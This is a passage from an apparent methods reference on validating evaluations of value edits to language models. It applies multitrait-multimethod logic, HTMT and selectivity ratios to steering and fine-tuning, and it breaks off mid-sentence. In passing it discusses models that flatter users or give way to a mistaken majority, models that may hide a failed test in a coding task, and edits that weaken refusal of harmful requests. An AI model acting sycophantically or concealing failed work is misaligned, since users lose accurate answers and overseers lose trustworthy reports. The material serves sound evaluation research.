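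score = a × trait + b × method + error

This separates the three sources directly and yields trait correlations free of random error. It often disappoints in practice, as Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. Estimation may not converge on a solution, or it may produce impossible ones, such as negative variances, even on simulated data built to fit the model. Simpler versions that drop one method factor or assume the methods are uncorrelated converge more often but describe method effects less fully, and experts disagree about which to use. All the standard versions also add trait and method effects together, so they miss cases where a method distorts one trait more than another.

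Two traits meet the Fornell-Larcker criterion if each explains more of the variance in its own items than it shares with the other trait. For each trait, the analyst squares the items' loadings (for a standardised item that reflects one trait, the loading is its correlation with that trait) and averages the squares. This average, called the average variance extracted, should exceed the squared correlation between the traits. In Pieters and colleagues' example, one scale has items with loadings of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, so its average variance extracted is 0.59. The other has three items with loadings of 0.70, so its average variance extracted is 0.49. The traits correlate at 0.80, which gives a squared correlation of 0.64, so both scales fail.

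The average variance extracted describes a typical single item and ignores how many items the scale has. Thirty items with loadings of 0.70 make a far more reliable scale than three such items, but the average is 0.49 for both. Pieters and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the criterion for scales with several items. They would replace the average with the reliability of the whole scale, and report how strongly the data support a distinction instead of giving a yes or no.

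The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) needs only the correlations among items:

HTMT = mean correlation between items of A and items of B / √(mean correlation within A × mean correlation within B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two Conformity items correlate at 0.64 and two Tradition items at 0.49. The four correlations between a Conformity item and a Tradition item are 0.42, 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54, which average 0.48. Then HTMT = 0.48 / √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.86. A ratio above the cut-off indicates a problem, and the usual cut-offs are 0.85 for a cautious judgement and 0.90 for a more lenient one. These two scales would fail at 0.85 but pass at 0.90, so an evaluator should choose the cut-off before computing the ratio.

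A third option is to test whether the ratio is significantly below 1, but this test can be very lenient. In an example from *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021), a ratio of 0.945 fails both cut-offs but passes the significance test, because the upper end of its 90% confidence interval is 0.99. The paper also shows that the ratio is biased when some items reflect their trait much better than others. Its variant of the ratio, also called HTMT2, reduces this bias by using geometric means throughout, but it works only if all the correlations are positive.

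The ratio treats different items as different methods, but items often share a method. Suppose sharing a method and sharing a trait each add 0.3 to the correlation between two items. If one questionnaire measures two unrelated traits, items within a trait correlate at 0.6 and items from different traits at 0.3, so HTMT is 0.5. Now suppose an evaluator measures one trait by two unrelated methods and mistakes it for two traits, one per method. Items within each supposed trait again correlate at 0.6 and items across them at 0.3, so HTMT is still 0.5 even though there is only one trait. A full matrix would distinguish these cases because it includes measurements of each trait by each method.

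### What Marsh and colleagues keep and replace

Marsh and colleagues keep Campbell and Fiske's matrix and comparisons but replace the raw correlations and the judgement by eye. They use several items for each combination of trait and method, and fit a factor model in which every combination is its own factor. The matrix then contains the correlations between these factors, corrected for measurement error. Because the model does not split scores into trait and method parts, it rarely has trouble converging. Each comparison becomes a difference between correlations, with a standard error.

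They demonstrate this on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, using five traits such as self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject) and extrinsic motivation. School subjects take the place of methods. Mathematics self-concept and physics self-concept correlate at 0.51. That is 0.31 higher (standard error 0.012) than the correlation between mathematics self-concept and physics extrinsic motivation, and 0.16 higher (standard error 0.015) than the correlation between mathematics self-concept and mathematics extrinsic motivation. Both differences are too large to be explained by sampling error.

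Across the matrix, correlations for the same trait in different subjects average 0.43. That is 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject. For mathematics, this second difference is zero. So the third criterion remains hard to meet even with a very large sample and a correction for error.

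Marsh and colleagues also split the criterion about patterns into two checks. They correlate the trait correlations from one method with those from another to see whether the traits relate to one another in the same way under both. They also compare the average sizes of the trait correlations to see whether one method inflates them more. In Campbell and Fiske's synthetic table, the patterns from any two methods correlate at 0.95 or higher. The average trait correlation is 0.42 for the questionnaire and 0.62 for each set of adults' ratings, which suggests a larger halo in the ratings.

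Their other change is to treat traits and methods symmetrically, since a "method" such as a school subject or an occasion may be interesting in its own right. This suits their data better than it suits most value edits, where an evaluator would usually consider a model's rating-scale habits a nuisance. The demonstration also provides little evidence about response habits, because most of the scores came from the same kind of self-report question. Their practical advice is easier to apply to value edits. They ask for at least two traits and two methods, recommend three or more of each and at least three items per factor, and suggest a sample of more than 200.

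### What follows for an edit

All these correlations require cases that vary. In psychology the cases are people, but for a language model they might be different personas or system prompts. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations are lower in a sample with little variation, so a model that answers almost identically every time could make two overlapping measures look distinct.

They also insist that researchers check their measures before testing how traits relate. In their example, a theory predicts that trait A correlates with trait B but not with trait C. If a researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behaviour, the results may fit the theory only because A and B share a method. An evaluator of an edit can make the same mistake by measuring Conformity with ratings and honesty with written dialogue. An edit that only changes how the model uses a rating scale would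 lower the Conformity score but not the honesty score, so it would look selective.

If the measures of two traits cannot be told apart before an edit, no result after it can show that only one trait changed. Suppose the Conformity and Tradition scales have a corrected correlation of 0.98. If both scores fall after the edit, one or both traits may have changed. If only the Conformity score falls, that still doesn't show that the edit was selective, because almost everything the scales had reliably measured was common to both. The difference could come from the wording of a few items, and the earlier data would not justify calling it a difference between Conformity and Tradition.

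The two scales' different responses to the edit could be indirect evidence that they measure two traits. Pieters and colleagues describe this kind of argument, in which two constructs count as distinct because they relate differently to something else, but they regard it as a complement to comparing the constructs directly. The different responses might justify writing better items and running the edit again. Until those items separate the traits, the evaluator should combine the two scales and claim only that the combined trait changed.

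## Choosing ways to measure a model's values

A multitrait-multimethod check needs methods that differ, and evaluators of language models have five main kinds. They can give the model a questionnaire, make it choose between options, have a judge score its free-text answers, record what it does in a simulated task, or read a trait from its activations. A distortion that stays the same before and after an edit largely cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, so the main concern is distortions that the edit itself can change.

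### Ratings and forced choices

Questionnaires are cheap, and they capture what a model endorses. They also capture how it uses a rating scale, since some models agree with almost any statement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate this habit from the trait with a simple equation for one answer:

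x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. The trait pushes the two kinds of answer in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction. If F and R are the average answers to forward and reverse items, then:

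trait = m + (F − R)/2
bias = (F + R)/2 − m

In an invented example, a model answers a Conformity questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, and its mean rating is 4.0 on forward items (F) and 3.0 on reversed items (R), before reverse-scoring. Its trait score is 3.5 and its bias is 0.5. After an edit, F is 3.4 and R is 2.4, so the trait score stays at 3.5 while the bias falls to −0.1. An evaluator who used only forward items would report that Conformity fell by 0.6, although the edit only made the model less inclined to agree.

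Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Among people, the averages for forward and reverse items correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait, as expected when answers mainly reflect the trait. Among models, the correlations ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still biased.

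The order of the answer options also affects a model's answers. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality, then reversed the options. On the sexism test, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% of its answers, Llama 3.1 8B kept 27%, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19%. Other changes to the prompts had less effect. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as people, and ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon usually left at least three-quarters of the answers unchanged.

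Some questionnaires check for careless answering by counting inconsistent answers to paired items. *MindShift* (2025) applies such a check, taken from a clinical inventory, to language models and finds that a model's scores are untrustworthy when its count is above the usual human cut-off. An evaluator could add such pairs to a values questionnaire and run the check before and after the edit.

Forced choices remove the rating scale, because the model picks A or B. They show which trade-offs the model would make, but a preference for one label or position can be mistaken for a value. If the risky lottery is always option B, for instance, a model biased toward the letter B will appear risk-seeking. Asking each question twice with the options swapped corrects for this. Forced choices, like rankings, measure values only relative to each other, so one value cannot fall without another rising.

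A model's choices can also depend on the task in which a question appears, which swapping options and rewording questions does not test. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million choices from five models. The models answered the same questions either in isolation or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing this context affected the choices far more than paraphrasing did. When models compared 15 countries on six traits, 37% of the tests between two contexts showed a significant difference. In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, the order of preferences stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

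Answers to the bare question can also differ from the average across contexts. In the country comparisons, all five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more under the bare question than they did on average. An evaluator who uses only bare questions therefore tests an edit in just one of many contexts, and users seldom create that context.

### Written answers, actions and activations

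Open-ended answers are closer to what users see, and they capture values that a model expresses without being asked about them directly. However, the scores also reflect the judge's habits. Besides the halo effect, LLM judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Length is relevant to verbosity but not to honesty. If it also affected honesty scores, an edit that changed the length of answers, as many do, could wrongly appear to change honesty.

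In a simulated task, the evaluator records what the model does, often using a fixed rule that needs no judge. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures risk-taking with a card game and sycophancy with a version of Asch's conformity experiments, in which everyone else gives the same wrong answer. Such tasks come closest to the behaviour that matters, but each covers only a small part of it, and the model's ability at the task can distort the score.

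A score meant to measure a model's values can also reflect what the model knows. Jung and colleagues had models recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and measured the difference in the neighbourhoods' economic standing. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, this gap grew from 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 3.21 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The larger model may have stronger racial associations, but it may also just know the cities better, since a model that cannot tell a rich neighbourhood from a poor one cannot sort people between them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a similar confusion in tests of ability, where the dominant factor behind many scores appears to be a proxy for model size. Comparing a model with its own edited copy removes the difference in size, but an edit that damages the model's knowledge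 could still narrow the gap and look like a gain in fairness.

Internal probes skip the text and estimate a trait from activations, as *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes for personality. They avoid rating scales and judges, but they are easy to misuse on a steered model. Suppose the probe measures how far the activation h points along a direction w, and both w and the steering vector v have length 1. After steering, the probe reads:

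w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If the probe uses the steering direction, w · v = 1 and the reading rises by exactly α, whatever the model writes. The result confirms only that someone added the vector. A probe on a later layer, built from different data, avoids this circularity. But it may still track the model's reports about itself and miss its behavior, since the research on risk-taking found separate directions for the two. A probe can help explain a change that other methods have shown, but it's weak evidence by itself.

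### What the validity studies found

Serapio-García and colleagues make the best-known case for personality questionnaires in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They measured five broad traits with a 300-item questionnaire and a 44-item one. To test discriminant validity, they took the correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for each trait and subtracted the absolute values of that trait's correlations with the other traits. They required an average difference of at least 0.40.

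| Model | Average same-trait correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Five of the 18 models reached 0.40. The second column matters because two questionnaires can agree well about each trait without separating the traits well, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. All the base models failed both checks. Among instruction-tuned models of the same family, the larger ones generally did better.

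The criterion is less demanding than it looks, because it compares each same-trait correlation with correlations between different traits on different questionnaires, which is the easier of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons. Both methods were also self-ratings. In one experiment, prompts that set a trait's level also changed the social media posts that four of the models wrote. This shows that a prompt can change both scores and behaviour, but not that a model's score without such a prompt predicts its behaviour. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, used a survey about shopping recommendations and found mostly good convergent and discriminant validity in four older models, but they too relied on rating scales.

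Jung and colleagues tested the link to behaviour directly. They paired the racism test with the housing task and the sexism test with 48 reference letters for invented men and women, in which they counted gender-stereotyped words. For morality, they asked for advice on 227 dilemmas and had GPT-4o label whether the advice favoured values such as care or authority. (Its labels matched human ones on 88% of a sample of 100.)

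The test scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, benevolent sexism with respect for authority at 0.43, and hostile sexism with fairness at −0.37. But none of the tests predicted behaviour. The correlations between test and task were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less sexist or racist answers on the tests tended to behave worse on the tasks.

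Model size may explain part of this. Larger models in a family tended to score lower on the racism test and show a wider gap in the housing task, and greater knowledge could cause both. Each construct also had only one task. Even so, the results give strong reason for caution about relying on agreement between questionnaires. A model that habitually gives the respectable answer would score lower on sexism and racism and higher on fairness, as theory predicts, even if its scores had no link to what it does elsewhere.

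These tests may use human concepts that fit models badly, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers nobody requested. Each of 25 models answered the items 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors: Responsiveness, Deference, Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. The models then answered 20 ordinary prompts five times each, giving 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these responses, and three LLM judges rated all 2,500.

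People and judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain this low correlation, since they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The gap was clearest for Guardedness, where people and judges agreed at 0.63 but self-reports correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Self-reports showed some agreement with human ratings only on Verbosity, at 0.40, and even that estimate is uncertain with 25 models.

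The factor closest to Conformity is Deference, which covers staying within the scope of a request and withholding judgement. People and LLM judges agreed at only 0.25 on Deference, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so an evaluator of a Conformity edit should not assume that an LLM judge will agree with people.

### Why two text-based methods can count as less than two

The pattern was different for Responsiveness, the factor for adapting to users and engaging with them. Self-reports correlated with the LLM judges' ratings at 0.53 but with the human ratings at 0.18, although the judges' and human ratings correlated at 0.59. Without the human ratings, the questionnaire and the LLM judges would have appeared to confirm each other.

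Contreras tests whether one shared trait could explain all three correlations. If the trait influences self-reports, judges' ratings and human ratings with strengths a, b and c, then self-reports and judges should correlate at ab, judges and people at bc, and self-reports and people at ac. The product of the first two correlations, ab²c, cannot exceed ac because b is at most 1. So self-reports and human ratings should correlate at about 0.3 or more, but they correlated at 0.18. With only 25 models, chance could explain the shortfall, so the evidence that self-reports and judges share a bias is only suggestive. Statistical controls for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the link.

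A plausible reason for such a bias is that training teaches many models a similar idea of a good assistant. One model may draw on that idea to describe itself, and another may use it to grade answers. Adding more judges would not help, because they could all have learned the same idea.

The cost of a shared bias can be worked out. Suppose two methods have errors of equal variance σ², where "error" means everything in a score except the trait, and these errors correlate at ρ. The average of the two scores has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging n fully independent methods would give σ²/n, so the two methods are worth

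n = 2/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. If ρ = 0, they count as two. If ρ = 0.5, they count as 1.33, and if ρ = 1, the second method adds nothing. For an edit, the relevant errors are those in the *changes*. Fine-tuning a model on blunt, self-assured answers might lead it to call itself independent on a questionnaire and lead a judge to score its prose as less conforming. Both scores would move because of tone, even if the model still gave way whenever a majority disagreed with it.

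Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, apply multitrait-multimethod logic to a more varied set of methods. They had models play personas and measured six personality facets with a self-report questionnaire, scenario choices scored with a fixed key, and open-ended answers scored by an LLM judge. The results met Campbell and Fiske's criteria in 68%, 75% and 63% of comparisons on three sets of personas. One set consisted of 75 famous people and fictional characters whose personalities an online community had rated. The correlation with those ratings was 0.62 for self-reports, 0.57 for scenario choices and 0.52 for open-ended answers. So questionnaires can work fairly well when a prompt supplies the character. But the same model produced all three kinds of answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge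 that their checks cannot separate the persona from the model's own style.

Different methods can also fail to agree at all. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two tools that score psychological traits in text and reports an average correlation of only 0.06 between their scores for the same trait. Correlations between different traits were similarly low, but this is not evidence of discriminant validity, because the tools do not agree on any trait. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) use the matrix more loosely, to sort nine existing metrics. If a model's answers shift under translation but not under paraphrase, they treat the shift as an effect of the method. They infer general instability only when answers shift under every kind of change.

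### Whether models have stable traits to measure

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the psychological profiles reported for language models come from the instruments rather than the models. They show that a model's apparent profile changes with the choice of test items, so a researcher could manufacture a profile by selecting items. Trhlik and colleagues argue from forced-choice results that a model has a family of stances that depend on context rather than a single set of preferences. If they are right, an edit to "the model's Conformity" may have no stable trait to change.

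The figures for response bias do not settle whether a model has firm traits, because they measure differences between models. If developers had trained every assistant to be equally agreeable, the trait would hardly vary between models, and bias would account for most of the remaining variation, however firm the trait was in each model. But the models in Meyer and colleagues' sample clustered near the midpoint of each trait, which weakens this argument, because strong shared traits would have put them nearer one end.

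Kocielnik and colleagues reply, more convincingly, that researchers have asked about the wrong things. Even in people, broad personality traits only weakly predict specific actions. The team therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the exact behaviour in each task, such as flipping cards carefully in the card game. When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, these answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is about as strong as the correlation in people. Broad personality scores barely predicted the models' behaviour.

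Some of that agreement came from the shared conversation. In separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The sycophantic behaviour did not carry over between settings, which suggests that the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Some models therefore show evidence of some stable tendencies, but the sycophancy result is discouraging for measuring Conformity with a questionnaire.

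Other evidence is also mixed. *PTCBENCH* (2026) finds that models' personality profiles are reproducible under neutral conditions and shift within limits when the described location changes, but that agent systems built on such models are less stable. Trhlik and colleagues summarise earlier work by Mazeika and others, in which 23 models chose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. Larger models had more coherent preferences, and preferences persisted after translation into seven languages, but that work did not vary the task around the question. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing characters with different levels of ADHD symptoms described themselves consistently throughout a conversation, but observers' ratings of the symptoms declined.

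Researchers also disagree on whether a model counts as one individual or as a population of possible characters. Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual, while Serapio-García and colleagues use biographies to create a population of characters. An evaluator can use both approaches, testing personas to check that the measures separate the traits and testing the ordinary assistant to measure how much the edit changed it.

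A value edit requires only that the model have a tendency that holds over a stated range of prompts, which an evaluator can test on the unedited model. If the Conformity score differs as much between two runs, or between a bare question and a news article, as between the original and edited models, the evaluator has no good basis to claim that the edit changed Conformity in general. A narrower claim about one context may still hold.

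### A minimum set

No published standard specifies how many methods to use when evaluating a value edit. The three methods below are a proposal for an edit that targets Conformity. They fail in different ways, and one of them requires neither the model's self-description nor a judge.

| Method | Example for Conformity | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ratings of statements about rules and other people's expectations | Equal numbers of forward and reverse items; both option orders; a fresh conversation for each item |
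| Judged open-ended answers | Advice to someone who dislikes a dress code or disagrees with friends | Several deployment contexts; judges from other model families who do not know which model wrote the answer; human ratings of a sample; a check on length |
| Actions scored by rule | Whether the model keeps a correct answer after several simulated colleagues give the same wrong one | A separate conversation from the questionnaire; a check that the model can answer correctly when alone |

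The non-target traits need the same three methods. For honesty, the action could be whether the model reports a failed test in a coding task, which a program can check. Forced choices are a good fourth method because they show trade-offs without a rating scale. They can't replace the actions, though, because a model that picks an option in a dilemma is only stating what it would do. Two questionnaires, or two LLM judges reading the same answers, should count as one method.

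Researchers with money for only two methods should drop the questionnaire. Contreras similarly advises basing claims about a model's caution or deference on rated samples of its behaviour, not on its descriptions of itself. Even a small study should keep the human ratings, because without them researchers couldn't tell whether the judge and the edited model merely associate the same style with less conforming answers.

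## Building the before-and-after matrix for an edit

Campbell and Fiske's matrix correlates scores across many people. An evaluator testing an edit has only one model, measured before and after, so each combination of trait and method yields a single change, which can't be correlated with anything. The evaluator can still use the matrix's logic by comparing changes instead of correlations. Different methods should all show a change in the target trait, and that change should be larger than the changes in other traits measured the same way. The adaptation below is original to this reference because no published standard describes one for value edits.

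### From correlations to changes

A change matrix has one row for each trait and one column for each measurement method. Each cell holds the standardised change, d, in that trait's score under that method. The evaluator uses the same prompts before and after the edit, so differences between prompts largely cancel. The evaluator then divides the change in score by the unedited model's standard deviation, because the edit may change the spread of the scores.

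This also works for actions that a program scores as yes or no. Suppose the unedited model gives in to a mistaken majority in 60% of trials. The standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, so a change of −0.6 standard deviations means the edited model gives in about 31% of the time.

Four criteria decide whether the matrix supports a claim of selectivity. Three of them follow comparisons that Campbell and Fiske made:

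| Classic matrix | Change matrix |
|---|---|
| Different measures of one trait correlate | The target moves in the intended direction under every method |
| They correlate more highly than different traits measured the same way | The target moves more than each non-target trait measured the same way |
| Traits relate in the same pattern under every method | Traits change in the same pattern under every method |
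| (no counterpart) | The target moves more than sham edits make it move |

The last criterion is new because an edit is an experiment and so needs a control. Psychologists who correlate test scores don't need one because they don't do anything to the people they test.

### Where the replication comes from

Psychologists get more evidence by testing more people. Researchers studying an edit can replicate a result across prompts, repeated samples, doses, repeated edits and several models, and each kind of replication supports a different claim.

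Using more prompts helps show that a change holds across situations. Twenty answers to one question about dress codes are not twenty independent cases, because they only measure the effect on that question more precisely. Ong and colleagues accounted for this when they measured the effects of steering on 67 behaviours. They tested each of 96 prompts at five steering strengths, with four answers at each strength. They fitted a straight line to the judged scores for each prompt and calculated the standard error from the spread of the 96 slopes, not from the 1,920 answers. When they rebuilt the whole matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model.

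Varying the strength of the edit shows whether the change grows with it, as a real effect should. For steering, the strength is α, and for fine-tuning it could be the number of training steps. The relationship need not be linear: a straight line fitted poorly in 12% to 23% of the cases Ong and colleagues tested, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

Repeating the edit means building the vector again from other examples, or training again with a different random seed or differently worded data. Without this step, the evaluator can draw conclusions about one edited copy of a model but not about the procedure that produced it. For example, Nie and colleagues' Conformity edit lowered ratings but moved verdicts on Reddit quarrels slightly the wrong way, by 2.4 to 3.6 points. Most of their Conformity statements were about restraint, such as adhering to an organisation's protocols. After they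 rewrote the statements to describe active behaviour and trained again, the average verdict moved the intended way in all three models, by 2.0 to 3.6 points. An evaluator who had tried only one wording would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method. Nie and colleagues also report small standard deviations over three runs (0.03 points for Conformity in Qwen3 8B), but those runs repeat the test on the same trained model, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

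Testing several models shows whether the result holds for more than one. The changes vary across models and edits, so with enough of either, the evaluator can correlate the changes across methods as Campbell and Fiske did. Few studies of a single value edit will have enough cases to do this.

The prompts that fill the matrix must be different from those the developer used to choose the edit's settings. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models on seven behaviours and picked the strongest setting that kept the estimated loss on three ability tests within a fixed limit. Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new questions. The average gain on the target behaviour barely changed, from 0.125 on the selection data to 0.124 on the new data, but of the 24 settings that had met a limit of one percentage point on ability loss, only nine met it again. Some of those failures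 may reflect the small samples, since Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. But a developer who searches for a setting with no visible side effects will tend to find one whose side effects were underestimated.

### What goes wrong when the target moves under only one method

The clearest warning comes from multiple-choice tests in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The paper built vectors from a dataset of social norms that labels each behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. The labels were lettered A, B and C. Each vector was meant to push the model from one label towards another, and under the original lettering it did, by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale.

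They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters to different labels. Under the five new assignments, the push towards the intended label ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, while the push towards that label's original *letter* stayed between 3.00 and 4.13. The push towards the intended label averaged about 1.0 over all six assignments, so most of the original effect came from the letter. On another dataset of moral judgements, however, the vectors' effect depended more on the meaning than on the letter.

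Raj found a different mismatch between multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers. In open-ended answers, an LLM judge's scores for sycophancy rose and fell as intended. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4, and steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and did not check the judge against human ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an edit that raises a trait's score in both directions is probably disrupting the model rather than controlling the trait.

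Requiring movement under every method will sometimes reject an edit that made a real change. Nie and colleagues' original edit fails this requirement, although it clearly changed how the models rate statements about Conformity. The evaluator can still make the narrower claim that the edit changed ratings.

### Two invented edits

The following numbers are invented. Two developers each try to lower Conformity, and an evaluator uses the three methods proposed earlier to measure Conformity and four non-target traits. For simplicity, each non-target trait changes by the same amount under all three methods.

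| Trait | A: ratings | A: judged answers | A: actions | B: ratings | B: judged answers | B: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (target) | −0.90 | −0.70 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −0.80 | −0.70 |
| Tradition | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Benevolence | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Honesty | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
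| Mean absolute non-target change | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Selectivity ratio | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The selectivity ratio in the last row is

selectivity ratio = |change in the target| / mean |change in the non-target traits|

The mean uses absolute values so that a rise in one trait can't cancel a fall in another.

Edit B lowers Conformity by 0.1 more than Edit A under every method, but it also lowers everything else by about half a standard deviation, including the refusal of harmful requests. An evaluator who measured only Conformity would miss these side effects and choose Edit B. Edit A's only sizeable side effect is on Tradition, which is next to Conformity on Schwartz's circle. The list of predictions allowed Tradition to fall by up to a set limit.

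Edit B comes close to passing the second criterion. Its change in Conformity is larger than every non-target change under all three methods, but under actions the gap between Conformity and refusal is only 0.1. If each cell has a standard error of 0.08 and the errors are independent, the difference between two cells has a standard error of 0.08 × √2 = 0.11. The gap between Conformity and refusal is then 3.5 standard errors under ratings, 1.8 under judged answers and 0.9 under actions, so Edit B fails under the last two methods if the evaluator requires a gap of at least two standard errors. Edit A's narrowest gap, between Conformity and Tradition under actions, is 0.35, or about three standard errors.

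With many more prompts, though, even a gap of 0.1 would be statistically significant, and Edit B would pass. The comparison shows only that the target trait changed most. The other traits could still have changed a lot, so each of them also needs its own limit, set in advance as an equivalence margin.

For the third criterion, the evaluator can correlate one column of changes with another, but should leave out the target row. If the actions in Edit A showed the 0.25 fall in honesty instead of Tradition, the methods would disagree about the side effect. The correlation between the ratings and actions columns would still be 0.88 with Conformity included, because its large change dominates both columns, but it would be −0.33 without Conformity. Four non-target traits are too few to estimate this correlation well, so in a small study it's better to examine each disagreement and find its cause.

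### What a single ratio hides

The ratio is useful for summarising published results. In the ratings that Nie and colleagues report for their Conformity edits, the ratio is 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.1 for Falcon3 7B and 7.6 for Qwen3 8B. The Conformity edit in Qwen was relatively unselective. The same procedure applied to Stimulation lowered that value by 3.25 points and moved the others by only 0.07, a ratio of about 46. These ratios don't measure behaviour, and a ratio based on the Reddit verdicts would be meaningless for the original Conformity edit because the target value moved in the wrong direction.

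An average can also hide one serious side effect. Suppose Edit C lowers Conformity as much as Edit A does, has no effect on Tradition, Benevolence or honesty, and lowers refusal by 0.40. Its mean non-target change is 0.10, so its ratios are 9, 7 and 6, the same as Edit A's. Most developers would accept Edit A and reject Edit C. Dividing by the largest non-target change instead of the mean shows the difference, giving 3.6 for Edit A and 2.25 for Edit C under ratings.

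The choice of traits can also inflate the ratio. If the evaluator of Edit B added sixteen traits that were unrelated to Conformity and did not move, the mean non-target change would fall from 0.50 to 0.10 and the ratio under ratings would rise from 2 to 10, even though the edit had not improved. Goyal and Daumé guard against this by asking whether steering preserves properties closely related to the target, which are the most likely to change.

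Noise has the opposite effect. Even if only the target trait changed, measurement error would make the absolute changes measured in the other traits larger than zero. With a standard error of 0.1 per cell, they would average about 0.08, so a perfectly selective edit that lowered Conformity by 0.9 would score about 11. Doubling the error would halve the score. Ratios from a large study and a small one are therefore not comparable, and very high ratios mostly reflect how precisely a change close to zero was measured.

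The ratio also ignores direction. Edit B lowers all four non-target traits, as broad loosening would, but the ratio would be the same if two had risen by the same amounts. A weak edit that moved Conformity by 0.09 and the other traits by 0.01 would score 9, the same as Edit A. The ratio should therefore always appear with the full matrix and the size of the target's change.

### Sham edits for steering

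A sham edit repeats the procedure without the intended content. For steering, the simplest sham is a random vector of the same length as the real one. If random vectors lower Conformity as much as the real vector does, the drop is only weak evidence that the real vector targets Conformity.

Steering in a random direction often has almost no effect, but not always. In a small control test by Ong and colleagues, random directions changed judged scores by about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, far less than a typical side effect of real steering. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a 32-billion-parameter model to write stories with more or fewer events that change relationships between characters. At the second-highest strength, the real vector raised the share of such events by 17.1 percentage points, and its reverse lowered it by 24.4. A random direction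 of equal size, at right angles to the real one, lowered the share by 6.6 points, and by 7.8 at the highest strength. Measured against the random direction instead of the unsteered model, the effects of the real vector and its reverse at the second-highest strength become +23.7 and −17.8 points. Jung, Kim and colleagues note that they used only one random direction, so another might have behaved differently.

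An evaluator should therefore run many shams and see where the real edit falls among them. If k of B shams move the target at least as far as the edit does, then

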